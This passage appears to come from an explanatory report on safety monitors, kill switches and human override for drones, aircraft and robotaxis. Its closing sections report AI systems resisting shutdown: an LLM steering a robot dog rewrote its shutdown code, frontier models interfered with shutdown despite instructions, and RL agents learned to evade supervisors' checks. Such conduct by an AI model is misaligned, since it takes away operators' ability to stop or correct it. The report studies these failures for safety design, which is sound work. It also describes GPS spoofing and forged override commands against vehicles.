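| Descent at 100 m/s | 50 m | 250 m | 300 m |
| A person who takes 5 seconds | 250 m | 62.5 m | 312.5 m |

If damage halves the braking power and the monitor still uses 20 m/s², the drone will sink 62.5 metres below the floor. The last row supports automatic fallback because, to give a person time to respond, the drone would have to stay more than 300 metres above the floor whenever it descended at that speed. That would rule out many low-level jobs.

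### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor doesn't intervene until the drone reaches the threshold, and then it takes over completely. The change can be abrupt, and control may switch back and forth near the threshold. A control barrier function restricts the commands gradually instead.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, their rule is

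rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly the less of it is left.

Let h be the drone's height above the floor. The rule then becomes

descent speed ≤ α × height above the floor

With α at 0.4 per second, the drone may descend at up to 80 metres per second when it is 200 metres above the floor, 50 at 125 metres, and 4 at 10 metres. At the floor, it must not descend. If a gust pushes it 10 metres below the floor, the rule requires it to climb at 4 metres per second or faster.

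A filter applies the rule by changing the controller's command as little as possible. It chooses the command that minimises

(command sent − command requested)²

among those that obey the rule. If the controller asks for a descent at 50 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the drone is 125 metres above the floor, and from there it slows the drone smoothly.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle can always follow the rule. A drone that follows the limit has to slow down at α times its speed, which here starts at 0.4 × 50 = 20 m/s², the most it can manage. With α at 0.5, it could keep its full speed until 100 metres but would then have to slow at 25 m/s², more than it can manage. Leaving delays aside, the filter's gentle approach starts slowing the drone at 125 metres, while full braking could wait until 62.5. A function h that includes the drone's speed as well as its height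 can recover much of that distance, but it is harder to construct.

For a full-size aircraft, with many more variables, finding a suitable h is very hard. The software that the US Air Force tested on the X-62A avoids the problem by prediction. As *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* explains, it keeps simulating what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight. The closer that predicted path comes to a limit, the more weight the backup gets:

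command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the jet is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. When λ reaches 1, the backup has taken over. In the flights, the software enforced limits on altitude, g-forces and where the jet could fly, alone and in combination. Its weak point is prediction, because small errors in the model or the sensors grow the further ahead it predicts.

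### False alarms and the F-16

The system that saved the student pilot in Arizona is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

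Its designers ranked their goals as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot and preventing collisions, in that order. This ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and then it can't prevent any collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers in 1995 had them fly toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers set a limit: the system is considered nuisance-free if it acts only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with alert pilots.

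As with the Patriot, real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate monitor can raise many false alarms. Even on an unmanned aircraft, each false alarm interrupts the job, and the owner may respond by weakening the protection. Uber responded to false alarms by having its system pause for one second before braking, and that pause preceded Elaine Herzberg's death.

Auto GCAS has the best record of any system of this kind. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts slightly fewer saves. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together, these figures imply the system could prevent nearly three quarters of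 F-16 deaths.

The counts come from the manufacturer and the Air Force. Nobody can prove that a given pilot would have crashed, but there is little doubt in the cases where the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over Nevada, about six months apart. The record is weaker evidence for unmanned systems in general, because Auto GCAS handles an unusually easy version of the problem. The ground does not move, the software has a map of it, and one manoeuvre is nearly always right.

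### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

If an altimeter reads 100 metres too high, a monitor that protects an altitude floor will act 100 metres too low, even if its mathematics is sound. A faulty sensor can also make an automatic safeguard act when nothing is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

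ASTM's input manager guards against such errors by rejecting impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and by comparing sources with each other and with models of how the aircraft can move. Auto GCAS doesn't attempt a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a navigation fault might make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. That is sensible when a pilot is aboard to take over. An unmanned aircraft needs another fallback, such as climbing to a height that is safe everywhere in the area.

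*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, warns that learned components can share design faults, just as fog blinds two identical cameras. A monitor that uses the same camera and network as the controller it supervises will miss any pedestrian the controller misses.

### The Cruise robotaxi

Developers of driverless cars call their fallback goal a "minimal risk condition", but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that this need not be the least risky option available. The industry's definition requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

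On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. If the car had braked at that moment, it would have missed her, but it sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

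Stopping was the right response, and the car should have stayed where it was. Instead, about a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because its software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The car began to pull over because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, although a camera showed her legs throughout. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, also found that the car's estimate of its own position was wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found no broken hardware or software, so a monitor for faulty parts would not have raised an alarm.

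Although only a machine could have braked in time before the impact, once the car had stopped it could have waited for remote help and blocked traffic for only a few seconds. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving again. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any detected collision. He suspects that public anger over robotaxis blocking the streets had pushed Cruise's designers toward clearing the lane quickly.

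California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because of how the company had reported the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that made them more likely to stay put after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

A fallback that waits for a person can also fail. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights there. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended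 the service a little after 7 pm (Mission Local, 2025). The service resumed the next afternoon.

A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests outnumber answers. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request and together answer 20 a minute. The wait is short if cars send 15 requests a minute, but if a blackout raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the real figures may be quite different.

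Stopping to request guidance from staff is a reasonable fallback for one car at one junction, but it fails when the same event makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. The number of staff then matters less than what a car does when no answer comes. It could, for instance, wait 20 seconds and then proceed as at a four-way stop if its sensors show that the junction is clear, or otherwise pull over where it will not block traffic. After a collision, however, it should keep waiting for an answer.

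Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It announced software that tells the cars about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the update was reaching the whole fleet. The update should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it does not address other events that would confuse many cars at once. Koopman, quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

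California had already passed a law in 2024 that deals with part of the problem. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to mark off an area electronically, and robotaxi companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This helps fire crews only if the cars can move without waiting for an answer from remote staff.

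## How human override works and how it fails

An override is a human command that stops, changes or takes over what a vehicle is doing. A delivery drone's operator could order it to land at once, cancel the drop but let it fly on, send it to another address, or steer it by hand. Each command works only if the link is live, the delay is shorter than the time left to act, the operator knows the command is needed, and the vehicle can still comply. For example, a robotaxi that waits for remote help is safe only if the help can reach it.

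| Command | Link | Time | What the operator must know | What the vehicle must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | One short message | Enough for the vehicle to halt or come down | That something is wrong | Stop without causing new harm |
| Abort the current action | One short message | Until the action becomes irreversible | That this action is wrong | Break off and carry on safely |
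| Change the goal | A longer message and a confirmation | Usually a minute or more | What the vehicle should do instead | Reach the new goal with the energy left |
| Take over | Continuous in both directions, with little delay | Enough to get oriented and then steer | The state of the vehicle and its controls | Respond to manual control |

A stop command requires the least from the link and the operator, but a lot from the vehicle. The EU's AI Act, as Nayak and colleagues quote it, requires that people can interrupt high-risk AI systems so that the systems "come to a halt in a safe state", which is harder for an aircraft than for a car.

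Taking over manually demands the most of the operator. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's air accident investigators, mentions a camera drone that switched to manual mode after a compass error. The drone was out of sight by the time the pilot realised it was not responding to the return-to-home command, and it drifted into the roof of a house. The pilot might have saved it by steering manually, but did not know in time that this was needed.

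### The last moment to abort

Suppose a drone is about to drop a parcel from 20 metres when a child walks into the drop zone. Video reaches the operator half a second late, a command takes half a second to arrive, and the release mechanism needs another half second to lock.

| Time | At the drone | On the operator's screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The child walks into the drop zone | The zone looks empty |
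| 0.5 s | The drone prepares to release | The child appears |
| 5.0 s | Last moment at which pressing "abort" helps | The parcel is on the drone |
| 6.0 s | The drone releases the parcel | The parcel is still on the drone |
| 6.5 s | The parcel is falling | The release appears |
| 8.0 s | The parcel lands | The parcel is about to land |

An operator who presses the button at 3 seconds prevents the drop. One who presses it at 5.5 seconds changes nothing, although the screen shows the parcel hanging safely under the drone for another full second. In general,

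last useful press = moment the action becomes irreversible − link delay − time the vehicle needs to comply

Every action has such a moment. A captain's order to hold fire does nothing about the rounds already in the air.

The Airspeeder accident shows how small the margin can be on a real flight. The Airspeeder was a 95-kilogram quadcopter that its Australian maker flew for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on 4 July 2019. If the pilot lost control, a colleague was to cut the power with a kill switch and let the drone fall inside a cleared area. A fall from 20 metres takes 2.02 seconds, during which the drone keeps moving forward, so for a safe distance d and a speed v

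time to press the switch = d/v − 2.02 seconds

The AAIB calculated this for a drone heading toward the guests from the edge of its display area. The last row of the table uses the same formula.

| Speed | To come down within the 45-metre buffer | To come down before the viewing platform, 75 metres away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 m/s, the legal limit for the flight | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s, the maker's planned top speed | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
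| 25 m/s, the highest speed it reached | Already too late | 1.0 s |

European guidance assumes a person takes two seconds to react. At the legal limit, that left a tenth of a second for the buffer. The manufacturer had allowed no reaction time in its calculation, which the regulator checked.

### A kill switch that had no effect

About 65 seconds after takeoff, the Airspeeder stopped responding. The colleague tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone kept climbing until its battery ran down, reaching about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. It then fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

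The kill switch was nominally independent. It had its own battery, radio frequency and receiver, which controlled a relay in the power supply to the flight controller. But it shared a box with that controller, and the maker had taken the box from another drone that had landed hard the day before. Nobody inspected the circuit boards before the box was reused. The crew had checked the main radio's signal around the display area, but not the kill switch's.

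The link to the switch was also one-way. It worked in a test before takeoff, but the crew could not tell afterwards whether it still did. The AAIB could not establish why the drone lost control, since it carried no flight recorder. The impact had damaged the switch, but it worked every time once investigators reattached its loose parts.

Two design choices made a hidden fault dangerous. After losing the pilot's signal, the drone levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting, and the relay let power through unless the kill switch cut it. The maker chose this wiring so that the drone could still fly if the switch failed. With the opposite wiring, a failed switch would have brought the drone down at once. The AAIB judged that this would have been better over an empty display area, and that cutting the power automatically as soon as the pilot's link failed would have been safer still. Over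 a town, though, the opposite wiring would make the 95-kilogram drone fall whenever a connection came loose.

Test ranges have long used dedicated flight-termination receivers to stop many rockets and large target drones. Each vehicle usually carries two, with their own batteries and antennas. The receivers accept only a few commands and act directly on the engine or a destruct device, so a crashed flight computer cannot block them. On ground robots, the equivalent is an emergency stop button that physically breaks the circuit to the motors.

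An override can't work if its signal doesn't reach the drone, however well built the receiver is. In their scoring system for cyber weapons, Nayak and colleagues give an override only half marks if it relies on a channel that may be unavailable in operation. Most drones in a war deserve the same mark because their overrides depend on such a channel.

### Permission that expires

Designers can remove the need for a stop signal by having the drone continue its task only while it has permission. The control station renews this permission repeatedly. If the renewals stop, the permission expires, and the drone breaks off its task and begins its lost-link procedure. Jamming therefore cannot keep the drone on its task against the operator's will.

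Suppose the station renews the permission every second, and each renewal allows the drone to carry on for T more seconds. T is then the longest that the drone can work without contact. If interruptions of the link occur at random, n times per mission, and last m seconds on average, the share of missions that end early is about

share ended = 1 − e^(−n × e^(−T/m))

The table assumes a drone flying at 20 metres per second and six interruptions in a one-hour mission.

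| Permission lasts | Distance without contact | Missions ended, 10-second interruptions | Missions ended, 60-second interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 100 m | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10 s | 200 m | 89% | Over 99% |
| 30 s | 600 m | 26% | 97% |
| 60 s | 1,200 m | 1% | 89% |

If the link drops out only briefly, a permission that lasts 30 to 60 seconds is a reasonable compromise. If jamming lasts a minute at a time, the permission would have to last three minutes to bring losses back down to 26%, and the drone could travel 3.6 km in that time. The enemy can also defend itself by jamming the link, since that alone sends the drone home. An army may accept this weakness in a drone that searches for targets in a city, but not in one that attacks warships on the open sea.

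A renewal that software sends automatically shows only that the radio works. Requiring a person to press a button shows somewhat more, but similar safeguards have failed on railways. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, a train driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently held down a pedal that would have stopped the train if released. Seven people died, including the driver.

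### When the person and the machine disagree

An override can conflict with a protection that engineers built in. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried to raise the nose while software responding to a false sensor reading pushed it down. The pilots' commands should have taken priority, because they had other instruments and could tell that something was wrong.

The mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows the danger of a human instruction that contradicts an automatic one. Two airliners were on course to collide, and their automatic warning systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him while the second crew followed their warning system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The crews would probably have avoided the collision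 if both had followed the controller or both had followed the warning systems. Airlines now train crews to follow the automatic system, and drones that avoid each other automatically need an equally firm rule about which instruction to follow.

Taking over can itself also cause an accident. In April 2006, the console flying an American border-patrol Predator B froze, and the pilot switched control to the one beside it, which a colleague had been using to run the camera. The lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the position that cut the fuel off. The engine stopped, and the drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but software that blocked the transfer until they matched would have been a better safeguard.

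These cases suggest that a person should make the final decision when they have information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. The machine should make it when it has the better information, when there is no time to check, or when the person may be unfit to decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

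Airbus's normal flight-control software doesn't let pilots exceed certain limits, while Boeing 777 pilots can exceed them by pulling harder. For unmanned vehicles, a useful compromise is to let almost any crew member make the vehicle more cautious, but require a second person's consent to switch a protection off. This arrangement fails where being more cautious can get people killed, as in air defence.

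### The override channel as a target

An attacker who can forge override commands can stop the vehicle or steal it. The basic defence is authentication. The control station adds to each command a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the vehicle acts only if its own calculation gives the same code. A counter in the message lets the vehicle reject a genuine "stop" that an attacker has recorded and sent again later. Encryption, which hides a command's contents, matters less here than proof of who sent it.

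The keys then become the weak point. If a whole fleet shares one key, capturing one drone may compromise the rest, so each vehicle should have its own key, and the operator should be able to cancel it. Strict security can also lock out the rightful operator, such as when a relief crew has the wrong key during an emergency. Designers can require less proof for a command that makes a multicopter hover than for one that hands over control or cuts the engine. None of these measures prevents jamming, because a jammer blocks genuine commands and doesn't need to forge any.

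An attacker can also misdirect an aircraft by sending it false satellite-positioning signals, without interfering with the command link. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands, New Mexico, with the government's permission. From several hundred metres away, they sent signals that made the hovering helicopter appear to be rising. Its autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to stop it hitting the ground. Encrypting the commands would not have helped, because every command was genuine. The pilot could save the helicopter because he was watching it directly instead of relying on the false position.

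Six months earlier, Iran had displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. The Texas demonstration makes the Iranian account more plausible, but it used civilian signals, whereas American military receivers can use encrypted ones. Neither government has published evidence that settles the matter.

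### Systems that learn from interruptions

A vehicle that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid human intervention because it reduces the vehicle's reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring how long each job takes, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the boxes fetched. If the robot were able to disable its shutdown button, the same incentive could lead it to do so.

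Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many algorithms estimate the reward that will follow each action in each situation. Q-learning updates these estimates as if the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, even if a person forced it. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates for the places where people interrupt, but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that it ends up behaving as if nobody would interrupt it again, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof assumes that the robot tries each of a limited number of situations over and over, which no real vehicle can do.

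*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies a riskier group of methods, which keep whichever behaviour earns the most reward overall. These give a system an incentive to avoid places where a supervisor might step in and to choose actions that evade the supervisor's checks. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a learning system found inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. But ignoring interruptions has a drawback, because a system that does so also fails to notice when damage has changed what its actions do.

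Developers of self-driving cars often want the opposite of safe interruptibility. If a safety driver grabs the wheel, the car should learn that it did something wrong. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), each practice run of a full-sized car ended when the driver intervened, and the engineers could delete runs that had ended for some other reason. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) applies a mild penalty at the start of each takeover, and the penalty is larger when the car's action differs more from the person's. Without such a penalty, a car can learn to rely on the driver to take over. When *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) removed its penalty, the simulated car drove straight toward the edge of the road.

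This kind of training is sound as long as the car can avoid interventions only by driving well. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a case in which a car has another way to avoid them. Adam's car drives ahead of Bob's on a narrow road, and Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes still work, but he is now afraid to use them, even on snow. Making each car safely interruptible by itself doesn't solve this. The paper proposes telling every car when a person has interrupted another one and leaving those moments out of its training.

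### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose a drone calculates that landing in a certain garden has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Landing without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the drone leaves the decision to the owner, and the owner always decides correctly, the bad landings never happen and the average rises to 7 points.

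If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than landing at once unless the owner is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the drone is 99% sure that the landing is good, asking is better only when the owner errs less than about 2% of the time. So a very confident machine has little reason to defer to a fallible person, even when its confidence is misplaced, and an uncertain machine may not defer either if the person errs too often. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when people are imperfect judges.

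The game also assumes that the machine can safely wait, which a drone six seconds from a helicopter can't do. In addition, few of today's drone controllers contain any model of what their owners want.

### The "rogue drone" and the robot dog

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites and killed the operator who kept forbidding it to attack. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Air Force said it had run no such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment". Hamilton also said that he had misspoken. The story illustrates the same incentive as the warehouse robot, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

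Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes tests in which a language model steered a robot dog around a room on patrol. When the model saw a person press a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by rewriting the code that carried it out. It resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer, but didn't end it in the simulation.

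In experiments with software tasks, whether an AI model resists shutdown depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an instruction not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that putting such an instruction in the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that resistance disappeared in its tests once the instructions said that shutdown took priority, and attributes the behaviour to a misguided effort to finish the task. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks in the Schlatter experiments involved serious harm, and that one of the 13 models accounted for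 most of the remaining problem. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

DeepMind's explanation is reassuring about the models' motives, but a moving vehicle is equally dangerous to someone standing next to it whether its software is protecting itself or has misread its priorities. No published case seems to show a vehicle in regular service learning to resist its operator. The known failures have more ordinary causes, such as a kill switch that could fail without warning, a lever in the wrong position or a pilot who noticed too late. The robot dog's shutdown button also had a design weakness, because it relied on code that the model could edit. A button wired to a relay in the motors' power supply would have stopped the dog even if the model had rewritten the code.
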